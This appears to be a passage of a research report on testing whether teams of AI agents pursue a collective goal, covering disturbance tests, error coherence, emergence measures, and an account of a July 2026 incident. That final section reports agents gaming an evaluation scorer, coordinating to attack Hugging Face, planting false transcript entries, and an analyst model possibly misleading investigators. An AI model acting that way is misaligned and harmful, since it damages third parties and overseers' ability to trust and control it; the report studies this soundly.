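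Ordinary statistics can fail to detect control. Powers asked people to keep a cursor on a target by moving a handle while an invisible disturbance pushed the cursor around. Their handle movements had a correlation of about −0.99 with the disturbance but close to zero with the cursor, which they could see. A manager who looked for a relationship between glove stock and glove orders might find none because the team controls its stock so well.

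The size of a response can mislead too. Marken notes that a cyclist has to squeeze the brakes differently on a wet road, so a change in the road can look like a change in the cyclist. If the supplier starts delivering only 80% of what the team orders, the team will have to order 25 boxes to replace 20 stolen ones, and it will look more responsive even though only the supplier has changed.

A thermostat passes this test, although a thermostat alone is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. The test identifies what a system holds steady. It doesn't show whether the system would stop if this no longer served any purpose, or whether one member or the whole team is responsible.

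### Five disturbances for the warehouse

The manager has to disturb the members as well as the stock to find out who is responsible. The table assumes that the team has been keeping gloves on the shelves by giving them priority over tape, and lists what each explanation from the start of the report predicts, with the buyer as the controller.

| Disturbance | One collective agent | A controller with tools | Independent members | Copies with a shared habit |
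|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell one member that tape now matters most | The others work around it, and the order changes little | The order changes a lot if the member is the buyer, and little otherwise | The order changes as far as that member's job allows | That member's step changes, and the others carry on as before |
| Remove a member | The others take over its work | The buyer replaces a lost tool, but without the buyer the aim disappears | The work goes undone unless somebody's own score suffers | The others do their usual steps and leave the gap |
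| Change the forecast from 60 boxes to 30 on its way to the buyer | Whoever can spot the error corrects it | The buyer corrects it if it notices, and the others only if asked | A member corrects it if the error would cost that member | All the copies tend to accept it, or all to doubt it |
| Close the usual glove supplier | The team finds another and reassigns work if necessary | The buyer finds another and directs the rest | Each member protects its own score | The copies try the same familiar alternatives |
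| Make missing tape cost more than missing gloves | The whole team moves to tape | The team moves only if the buyer's own reward changes | Each member follows its own reward | The team keeps buying gloves first |

No single row settles the question. For instance, a collective agent and a controller could both replace a closed supplier, so the manager would have to remove the buyer to tell them apart. Independent members who all earn more when the team does well might act like a collective agent in every row, unless the last row uses a payoff that sets their interests against the team's, as in the query game.

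The members also need the means to compensate. If only the forecaster can read the sales records, removing it will leave the team without a glove forecast, however strongly the others pursue the team's goal. Before removing a member, the manager should therefore check that the remaining members can do its job when asked. They must also be able to notice the disturbance. A buyer that sees only the forecast cannot tell that the figure of 30 should have been 60.

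If a disturbance is an instruction, such as telling one member that tape now matters most, that member may tell the others, who may follow it instead of compensating for it. A team with a collective goal would then look as if it had none, so the manager should run the first test both with and without letting that member mention the new instruction. A harmless disturbance, such as listing the products on the form in a different sequence, would show how much the team's orders shift whenever anything changes.

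Giving up is not always a failure either. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama count compensating for disturbances and switching strategies among the requirements of goal-directed behaviour, but they also allow an action to end in "coherent abandonment". If every glove supplier doubles its prices, the team should buy tape first under the candidate utility function, since gloves then cost $20 a box. A team that kept restoring its glove order at that price would be compensating for the disturbance without pursuing that goal.

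Nobody appears to have tested a team of language models with this set of disturbances. The closest experiment to the corrupted-message test is Ko and colleagues' work with misleading advisers, but it measured how well one member resists bad input, not whether a team would restore a disturbed outcome.

### Repairing a fault without pursuing a goal

Engineers build systems that recover from failures, and this recovery can look very much like pursuing a goal. Giusti's *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) lists robustness to the failure of individual agents as one benefit of spreading control across many. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed such a system for groups of flying robots in *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms*. They represent a shape as a density that the robots move to match, without assigning any robot to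 a particular place. If some robots fail, the rest spread out to fill the gaps without a central planner intervening. Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulations, with 15 quadrotors indoors and with four outdoors.

These robots can also change formation when somebody gives them a new one. But suppose their mission is to watch for smoke, and the smoke drifts out of the area the formation covers. Robots that only follow the formation will keep filling gaps in it even though they can no longer detect the smoke, while robots that pursue the purpose of the mission will leave the formation and follow the smoke. Removing a robot would not tell these two designs apart, because both would close the gap.

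The warehouse software may have similar repairs built in, such as restarting a member that crashes, resending a message that fails to arrive, and switching to a second supplier when the first is closed. The team could then do well in three rows of the table just by following these rules, without any further goal. One remedy is to use disturbances the designers did not plan for, such as a supplier that stays open but sends the wrong size.

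A better test is to disturb the system when the repair would be pointless. The manager could close the usual supplier in a week when the whole team knows that every glove customer has cancelled. Software that repairs faults would still order 60 boxes from another supplier, while a team trying to prevent shortages would have no reason to order any. Changing the reward for success also separates the usual outcome from whatever made it worth having.

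### Perturbing opinions

A team can also return to the same answer because its members agreed before they met. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, tried to separate agreement that members reach by influencing one another from agreement that comes from the underlying model. Each agent held an opinion, such as how far it accepted a claim, as a number from 0 to 100.

Yang first measured the coupling gain of five models, which is the slope of an agent's new opinion against its neighbour's. The agent reads a neighbour's opinion and gives its own again, and the tester repeats this while changing only the neighbour's number. The gain is 0 for an agent that ignores its neighbour and 1 for one that fully adopts its neighbour's opinion. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest gain at 0.43, followed by Qwen3.7 Max at 0.28, Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.25, GPT-5.5 at 0.18 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.15.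 Rewording the prompt made little difference. Neither did presenting the number as an impersonal figure instead of a neighbour's opinion, so the gain measures how far any evidence moves an agent, not just social influence.

For groups, Yang varied the members' starting opinions and recorded where the group ended up. In the simplest version of the theory, the members' final average is

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × the model's own answer

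where κ runs from 0, when the group simply averages its members, to 1, when it ends at the model's own answer wherever it began. A tester can estimate κ by plotting final averages against starting averages, since the slope of that line is 1 − κ. In this theory κ equals the pull of the model's own answer divided by 1 minus the coupling gain. With a pull of 0.3 and a gain of 0.4, κ is 0.5, and a group that starts at 80 with a model whose own answer is 20 will finish at 50.

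On debatable topics, such as remote work and nuclear power, groups built from four of the models roughly averaged their members' opinions. On settled questions, the results depended on the model. Groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 that discussed whether the Earth is flat ended about 46 points lower than they began, while groups of Gemini stayed within a point of their starting position. Yang argues that an earlier study of consensus among language models had mixed debatable and settled questions.

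Opinions near 0 are a problem because a group can't go below the bottom of the scale. Yang therefore also used facts with answers nearer the middle, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (about 71). Groups of Qwen ended at the same answer whether they started at 15 or 90, while groups of DeepSeek and Gemini stayed close to where they started.

These results complicate the idea of plasticity, because reaching one outcome from every starting point is a sign of a goal but also what Yang's test classes as an artefact of the model. Suppose the warehouse manager gives the members opening proposals of 40, 60 or 80 boxes, and they always settle on 60. The manager should then ask each member alone. If each also answers 60, a shared habit is enough to explain the result. If they answer 80 alone but 60 together, the habit can't explain it, though a rule for combining their answers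 still might. The manager could then raise the cost of missing gloves to test whether 60 is a target that depends on the payoff.

The coupling gain for one neighbour poorly predicted whether groups would agree. When six agents exchanged written arguments, the models with the lowest gains, Claude and GPT-5.5, reached close agreement, with average final spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points respectively. DeepSeek had the highest gain, but its groups stayed divided, as did those of Gemini and Qwen, with spreads of 59 to 76 points. How far a model moved when it faced a whole group that argued in writing did predict agreement. Across 16 models, this measure had a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread.

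The warehouse manager should therefore measure influence in the team's real conversations, because a test with two agents and a number could rank the members in the wrong order. Yang's groups had only six to ten agents and talked for a few rounds, and most conditions had three to five runs. The formula for κ is also only a rough guide, because it assumes that agents keep returning to their first opinions, while the two models that moved most were anchored to their latest ones. Even real consensus in Yang's sense shows only that members influence one another, because a group that averages its starting opinions reaches agreement without having a target of its own.

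### Consistent errors and scattered ones

The spread of a system's repeated runs can be informative too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They ran each model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how far individual runs scatter around that average. Their measure of error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if every run makes the same mistake and 1 if the mistakes cancel out on average. For multiple-choice questions, where a result is a set of probabilities, they measured bias and variance using distances between probability distributions. For programming tasks, they recorded which automated tests each run's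 code passed and compared this with passing them all.

The experiments covered Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, usually with at least 30 runs per question. In all of them, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate but still much more incoherent.

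Larger models did not reliably make more coherent errors. The bigger versions of Qwen3 made more coherent errors on easy questions but somewhat more incoherent ones on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Larger networks had lower bias and variance, but bias fell faster with size, so variance made up a greater share of the remaining error.

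Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But the intended answer was clear in their tasks, and they caution that if developers train a model toward a badly specified objective, bias may come to account for most of the error as the model improves. All the frontier models they tested were from 2025, and each worked alone.

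A high score can also hide a consistent purpose. Consider three versions of the warehouse team in the week when gloves cost $12 a box, and suppose the right order includes 56 rolls of tape:

| Tape ordered over many runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 rolls every time | 36 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 36 rolls in half the runs, 76 in the other half | 56 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
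| 36 rolls in one run in ten, 56 in the rest | 54 | 4 | 36 | 90% |

The third team always errs in the same direction and by the same amount, but its error-incoherence is 90% because it rarely errs. A team that makes the same mistake in a fraction q of its runs has an error-incoherence of 1 − q. The third team might be slipping occasionally, or it might cut tape whenever it believes nobody will check the order. To find out, the manager would have to look at the failed runs separately and disturb whatever they had in common, for example by announcing a check.

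### Scoring a team's repeated runs

Hägele and colleagues' split of error into bias and variance applies directly to a team, because it needs only final results and a target. The manager runs the same week many times from the same starting point and scores the joint orders against both the order the designer wanted and the order the suspected goal predicts. A team that pursues the suspected goal should show a large, steady bias against the designer's order and little error of any kind against the predicted one. A team with no settled aim should show high variance against both.

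Averaging several answers, like taking a majority vote, reduces variance without any cooperation, so low variance is weak evidence of a collective goal. Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of separate answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If one copy's orders had a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 90, their error-incoherence would be 47%. Averaging the orders of three separate copies would reduce the variance to 30 and the error-incoherence to 23%.

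Averaging answers is often impossible once a team has started to act, because the team can't take back an order that has already shipped. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. This gives the manager another way to detect compensation. If the team runs for 20 weeks without a reset, and errors in one week carry over into the next, the orders from different runs should spread further apart over time unless the members correct the errors.

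The same record can reveal drift from the assigned goal. Suppose the average order was on target in week 1 but is 15 rolls short of what the goal requires after 20 weeks. This is a growing bias, with the runs moving together. If the average is still on target but the runs range from 30 to 80 rolls, the team has become less reliable without moving toward anything else. If the runs have drifted together, the manager can restore the original instructions in some of them and see whether the orders return to target. If they do, the members had probably lost track of the goal during the long run. If the members keep steering the order back to where it had drifted, the manager should change their instructions one at a time to find what is holding it there.

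## Measuring how far the members work as a whole

Changing members' instructions one at a time shows which of them can change a team's result, but not how much the result depends on what the members do in combination. Information theory can measure this from records of behaviour, and researchers have used it to judge when a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. The measures are easy to apply to an unfamiliar team because the tester doesn't have to guess at its goal. For the same reason, a high score doesn't show whether the team has one.

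### Mutual information

The mutual information between X and Y is the number of bits by which learning X reduces the entropy of Y, or the uncertainty about it, which is written H(Y):

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose the warehouse team puts gloves first in half of all weeks and tape first in the other half. If the final order always follows the buyer's draft, the draft carries 1 bit about the order. If the two agree in 90% of weeks, it carries 0.53 bits, and if they agree in half of them, it carries nothing.

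Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* that a value of zero is ambiguous. X and Y may be unrelated, or Y may never vary. If a team puts gloves first every week, there is no uncertainty about the order to reduce, so no member's behaviour carries any information about it, however hard the members work to keep it that way. Like a correlation, the measure can therefore miss the teams that pursue a goal most successfully.

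### What only the pair reveals

Partial information decomposition splits the information that several variables carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, illustrate these with a pair of eyes. What a person can still see with either eye closed, such as colour, is redundant. What only one eye sees is unique. Depth is synergistic because it comes from using both eyes.

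Suppose the warehouse's order form has an "urgent" box that the forecaster and the buyer can each click. Each clicks it in half of all weeks. The table shows how many bits of information their clicks give about whether the order goes out as urgent.

| Rule for an urgent order | Forecaster's click alone | Buyer's click alone | Both clicks | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the buyer's click counts | 0 | 1 | 1 | Unique to the buyer |
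| The two always act alike, and either click is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| A second click cancels the first | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |
| Both must click | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | Mixed |

The two members click independently in every row except the second. In the third row, the buyer's click alone predicts the order no better than chance, but the two clicks together predict it every time.

The last row is harder to divide up. The tester can measure what each member's click reveals alone and what the two reveal together, but these three figures don't determine the four parts (one redundant, two unique and one synergistic), so the tester has to add a rule. A simple rule sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two members' individual figures, which makes 0.5 of the 0.81 bits synergistic. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*,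 work through the same case with a stricter rule, which counts only what someone could disclose without revealing anything about either click alone, and get 0.31 bits of synergy. The last row also describes a form that needs two signatures, so any firm with such a form has some synergy in its orders.

The answer also depends on how the tester chooses the parts. In the third row, the tester could describe the same clicks with two other variables, whether the forecaster clicked and whether the two members did the same thing. The second variable then predicts the order alone, so what was synergy now counts as unique information. Mediano and colleagues consider this reasonable, because a measure of how a whole relates to its parts should change when the parts do. An agent team divides into parts more naturally than a brain does, but the tester still has to decide whether a part is a member, a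 message or a week's work.

### From one moment to the next

To apply this to a team over time, the tester asks whether some feature of the whole predicts the future in a way that its parts do not. The most widely used version, which its inventors call the practical criterion, is

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − the sum, over all members, of I(that member now; V next)

where V summarises the whole team, such as its total order. A positive score means that the summary predicts its own next value better than the members' separate contributions would suggest. A negative score is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts information that several members share once for each of them.

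*Reconciling emergences* (2020) tested the criterion on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some patterns of cells travel across the grid like particles, and the type of particle met the criterion when particles collided. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* reports that the method also identified the movement of simulated bird flocks and the way brain activity represents movement. Cells in the Game of Life have no goals, so a positive score is not by itself a sign of a goal.

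A positive score may not even be a sign that the parts interact. Liardi and colleagues studied points that take random steps along a line, sometimes with springs between neighbours. Ten points with no springs never affect one another. Yet after ten steps, by the paper's formulas, their average position carries 1.73 bits of information about the average one step later. Each point's own position carries about 0.07 bits about that later average, which adds up to 0.69 for all ten, so the score is 1.04 bits. The average predicts its own future well, but each point alone predicts it poorly because it accounts for only a tenth of the average. Weak springs would slightly lower the score, since each point's position would then reveal more about the rest. Liardi and colleagues suggest calling such an average "statistically autonomous" instead of emergent.

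### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to use these measures on teams of language models. In each round of Riedl's game, ten agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Afterwards each agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know the size of the group or what the others picked.

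Members that all reason alike get stuck. If the target is 123 and ten agents each pick 12, the total is 120, and if they all then move to 13, it is 130. They could win if seven stayed at 12 and three moved to 13, but nobody tells them who should do which. In preliminary runs, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, and Riedl chose groups of ten because the game was hardest for them.

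The main experiment ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character with a name, a job and a personality. The third condition added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do and adjust to complement them.

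Riedl converted each pick into its difference from an equal share of the target and recorded only whether it was relatively high or low. He then ran three tests:

- Emergence capacity is the synergy in a pair, meaning what two members' current picks reveal together, and neither reveals alone, about the pair's next picks. A group's score is the median over its 45 pairs.
- The practical criterion uses the group's error, the total minus the target, as V.
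- The coalition test measures how well three members' picks predict the group's next error, a quantity written I3, and how much better they do than the best pair among them, written G3. Again the score is a median, this time over 120 triplets.

Each score needs a null model, and Riedl made two by shuffling the records. The row shuffle swaps the picks among members within each round. The group's total stays the same, but no member keeps a consistent role, so any structure that depends on who does what disappears. The column shuffle cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and puts them in random order, which breaks the link between one stretch of play and the next.

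A group could beat the column shuffle without coordinating. If ten members each drifted in their own way, like the unconnected points, reordering the rounds would break their continuity, so their real record would probably beat the shuffled one. Shuffling would also remove the pattern produced by members reacting separately to the same "too high" feedback. To address these problems, Riedl removed steady time trends from the data and, as a stricter check, compared the groups with simulated agents that search for the midpoint and ignore everybody else.

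### What the GPT-4.1 groups did

After Riedl removed time trends and corrected for estimation bias, groups in all three conditions scored higher than the shuffled data on the practical criterion (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for plain groups, 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ with personas and 0.02 with the instruction to think about others). The typical effect was small, with a median of 0.073 across all groups, and at least a quarter of groups scored below zero.

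Only about 3.5% of the individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, yet the pooled p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. Riedl pooled the results by Fisher's method, which adds up −2 × ln(p) over all the experiments and compares the sum with what chance would give. Many mildly low p-values can make the sum very large. If all 600 groups had a p-value of exactly 0.25, none would be significant, but the pooled p-value would still be below 10⁻¹⁶. In a later run with a smaller model, a similar share of the groups (3.3%) fell below 0.05, but the pooled p-value was 1.

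The pooled test therefore supports the claim that the 600 groups, taken together, don't behave quite like their shuffled copies. It doesn't show that a typical group is integrated or identify which groups are. It is also very sensitive to flaws in the null model, because a slight mismatch shared by every group adds up just as a real effect would. The warehouse manager, who has one team, would learn almost nothing from a test that flags 3.5% of teams at a threshold where chance alone would flag 5%.

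Emergence capacity gave stronger results for single groups but a less stable picture. With two categories for each pick, 32% of the groups were individually significant. When Riedl used three categories instead of two, the answer depended on the comparison:

| Test of synergy in pairs | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups below p = 0.05, two categories | 37% | 44% | 18% |
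| p-value, three categories, time trends removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| p-value, three categories, against simulated midpoint searchers | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl argues for relying on the last row because it removes whatever agents would produce by following the feedback independently, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the groups told to think about others are the only ones that fail in the second row and the only ones that pass in the third, so the finding that synergy exceeds its null in every condition holds only for some versions of the test.

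The clearest difference between the conditions was in I3. Three members' picks predicted the group's next error no better than chance in plain groups (p = 0.974) or with personas (p = 0.846), but they did better than chance when agents were told to think about others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Riedl compares the first two conditions to a gas and describes the third as a stable collective state. His measure of "total stability" gives nearly the same p-values, but it isn't separate evidence, because it is I3 divided by the entropy of the group's error, which is about 1 bit by construction. Agents in the third condition also had more distinct and lasting roles, but their prompt told them to consider whether others were guessing high or low and to complement them, so to some extent they were following instructions.

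G3 was about zero in both persona conditions and only slightly above zero in plain groups (p = 0.026), so a third member added almost no information beyond what the best pair provided. Riedl's explanation is that agents see only the group's result, so they adjust to it and can't form ties with particular colleagues. Members would then share much of the same information about where the group is heading.

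None of this made a significant difference to how often the groups won. Riedl also related success to the synergy and redundancy in each group's first ten rounds. He used the early rounds because losing groups play for longer and have more time to develop patterns. Neither quantity predicted success alone, but their combination did (an interaction of 0.24, p = 0.014). Each unit of redundancy raised the benefit of synergy, measured in odds, by about 27%. Riedl reads this as a need for both a common aim and complementary roles, which also fits research on human groups. The interaction is one moderately significant result from a long series of analyses. In addition, about 23% of the groups finished before round ten, and Riedl reweighted the others to account for them. A test of whether thinking about others raised success by raising synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

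### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four more models, running 100 groups of each in every condition.

| Model | Won, plain | Won, personas | Won, personas and thinking about others | Pooled p-value, practical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
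| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

The smallest model mostly swung between too high and too low. For the three stronger models, personas accounted for most of the improvement over plain groups. The instruction to think about others helped one of them a little and made the other two do worse.

Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, often got caught in loops. When told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, its agents looked for a whole number in between instead of concluding that the others' picks had changed. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. Qwen3 groups also showed no significant I3 in the pooled test, although they won more than half of their games. A group can evidently succeed at this task without the stable collective state that I3 is supposed to detect. Triplets did add information beyond pairs in the pooled tests for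 the three stronger models, so the result for GPT-4.1 may not generalize.

### Should claims of emergence need such measures?

Riedl and Rosas argue that claims of emergence or synergy need a common definition, because without one nobody can compare or even properly dispute them. Researchers use these terms when a team outperforms its members, when a language model gains an ability that nobody can trace to one component, or when a person and an AI succeed where each fails alone. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

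This improves on saying that a team is more than the sum of its parts, because a team can fail the test. Rosas and Riedl also address the objection that simpler or different methods would do. They accept that researchers can keep using these, including causal abstraction, but argue that only a decomposition separates redundancy from synergy. Both have a stake in the proposal, as Rosas helped to develop the measures and Riedl ran the guessing game. They summarize that experiment as having confirmed emergence, which is a firmer conclusion than the tests with three categories allow.

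Their guidelines for other researchers are more cautious. Researchers should state what they treat as the parts, the target and the time step, and try at least one alternative for each. They should report more than one rule for redundancy, compare every score with a suitable null, and first check that their software recovers known cases, such as the cancelling clicks. The guidelines also distinguish between detecting synergy, locating it, and showing by randomised changes what causes it. Riedl randomised the prompts, so the differences between conditions are causal. The synergy inside each group is still only a pattern in observed behaviour, and Riedl and Rosas warn that a pattern involving many members doesn't imply that the mechanism behind it also involves many members.

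Several limits apply with particular force to agent teams:

- Records are short. Two members with two categories each have 16 combinations of current and next picks, and a 15-round game supplies 14 transitions to fill them. With three categories there are 81 combinations. Sparse data makes synergy look larger than it is, and the usual corrections remove only part of the error.
- Tests on pairs miss synergy that needs three or more members. If three people could click the urgent box and each click reversed the last, no pair would predict the order. An exact decomposition becomes impractical at about six variables.
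- The result depends on the chosen group signal. Riedl used the group's error, which the task makes an obvious choice. For the warehouse, the manager could choose total spending, the glove order or the number of shortages, and each might give a different score.
- There has been only one task, which Riedl chose because identical strategies fail at it.

### A large society that rarely interacts

Riedl's groups were small and had a common task. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment with no common task. They asked whether the agents show collective intelligence without a protocol to organise their work. They define collective intelligence as a group result better than the best member could achieve alone.

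Researchers placed their own agents, disguised as ordinary users, among the others and had them post problems without steering the discussion that followed. The problems came in three levels of difficulty, so that the researchers could trace a failure at a higher level to a lower one.

The hardest level used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic problems. Agents commented on only 35 of them (1.6%). At least one comment had the right answer on four questions (0.19% of the total), and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Li and colleagues ran the single models with extended reasoning switched off, so the comparison, if anything, favors the network.

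They also gave the 35 discussions, with explicit answers removed, to nine models as extra reading. Three models did better, one did the same and five did worse. With so few questions, a single answer changes a score by 2.9 percentage points, so the safest conclusion is that the discussions did not consistently help. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

At the middle level, an agent posted a school arithmetic problem and others supplied the necessary facts in separate comments. Nobody else replied to 93 of the 103 posts. The other 10 drew 17 comments, of which 12 attempted an answer and 11 were correct. The easiest level asked agents only to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 such posts, 35 got no reply. The other 15 drew 17 comments, and only 6 of those continued the count.

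Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers alone don't produce collective intelligence and that the main obstacle is sparse, shallow interaction. The evidence for sparse interaction is strong, and their analysis of ordinary posts supports it, since most discussions stop after one round of replies. But the agents had no reason to answer the experiment's posts, so the experiment measures willingness to take part more than ability to work together. Agents that don't exchange messages may also still depend on one another. Those in the guessing game never exchanged a message, yet they developed complementary roles through the feedback they shared.

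The test also concerns performance, which does not always accompany agency. A committee may steadily pursue one aim and still do worse than its cleverest member, while a market with no aim may find better prices than any trader. A society that ignores quiz questions could still act together on something its members care about, but the results give no reason to think this one does.

### Is integration evidence of a goal?

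The measures respond to how information about an outcome is spread across the members, and different explanations of the same outcome can spread it in similar ways:

| How the warehouse team works | Where the information about its orders probably lies |
|---|---|
| The buyer controls the others | Mostly in the buyer's behaviour, and also in that of any member that repeats its requests |
| Copies share a habit | Redundantly in all of them |
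| A written rule requires two signatures | Partly in the pair, as synergy |
| The members jointly pursue a goal | In any of these patterns, or nowhere if the outcome never varies |

A system can show synergy without having a goal. A form that requires two signatures produces it, and Riedl notes that it also arises among simple learning agents and in contagion. He cautions against taking it as a sign of sophisticated cognition.

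Synergy is also not necessary for a team to act as one goal-directed agent. Suppose any member of the warehouse team can do any other's job, and all three monitor the glove shelves. If the manager removes one, the others fill in. Disturbance tests are designed to detect this kind of compensation, which depends on several members having the same information. Riedl and Rosas associate redundancy with robustness and synergy with fragility, since losing one source can destroy information that only the combination provided. A team that pursues its goal in the most reliable way might therefore score low on synergy.

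A well-controlled positive result supports a narrower conclusion. It suggests that modelling the members one by one will lose information that predicts the outcome, which is a reason to try modelling the team as a single agent. It can also indicate which members to disturb together. Interventions measure influence more directly, as Yang's coupling gain does for one agent and its neighbour.

The manager could combine the two kinds of test by recording many weeks of picks and orders before and after reversing the penalties. If the orders switch from gloves to tape, the information measures can help show whether the change came from one member, from all of them in the same way, or from a combination that no single member's behaviour reveals. If the orders are still for gloves but the members' picks are as tightly coordinated as before, the coordination probably comes from a rule or a habit,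 even if its synergy is high.

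## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone began working together. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a computer-security test, and about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents left a detailed record of their actions and the reasons they gave, so researchers can ask the questions behind the earlier tests about a group that no researcher designed.

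The fullest public account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, is partly based on METR's findings, so the two are not independent evidence.

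### How the group formed

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed they could leave messages for one another in an internal service they all used.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841 started the message board that most of the others later used. In its first message, it asked for help with its own impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July the group had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

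The agents soon worked out how to get the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had found its flag. OpenAI had not set up that check, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead they spent days looking for a general way to make an impossible task look solved. They split the work into several large projects, such as building easier versions of the target programs and finding out how the scorer worked.

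This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, because some agents thought the company's servers might hold records that would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working login details, and early the next day it got access to files on the servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then the agents had not found a general way past the scorer.

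### What the record can support

The investigators had the messages posted on the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. They picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that posted them. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the analysis. The same model had supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended for release. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors, often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. METR could not rule out that it misled them on purpose. This is a serious weakness for judging unity, because exaggerating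 coordination makes a group look more like one agent.

Agents also planted false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but may have missed more convincing ones. These entries probably distort the picture of the group less than the choice of analyst does, because the agents were trying to fool the scorer and the messages on the board are a separate record.

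The transcripts come only from agents that used the board, so they don't show how the tens of thousands of other agents behaved. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. If so, the agents that used the board already had similar aims, and their agreement is weak evidence that the group gave them a new aim.

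OpenAI has deactivated the research model and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers, so for now nobody can rerun the incident with one thing changed. Each of the earlier tests therefore has to rely on disturbances that happened to occur during the incident.

### Did one goal predict what the agents did?

Most of what the agents did is equally consistent with each agent trying to pass its own test and with the group trying to get as many members as possible to pass. A general way past the scorer would serve both aims. Evidence for a group goal has to come from actions that set an agent back more than they could help it.

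GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the transcripts of 100 agents with their reasons for joining the attack. All 100 joined during the peak hour for joining, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Access to shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
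| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting its target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. Taken at face value, the labels suggest that the agents pursued individual goals, since only 21 agents mentioned the group's interest. But an agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged that understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100. Understanding the scorer would have helped the group as much as the agent.

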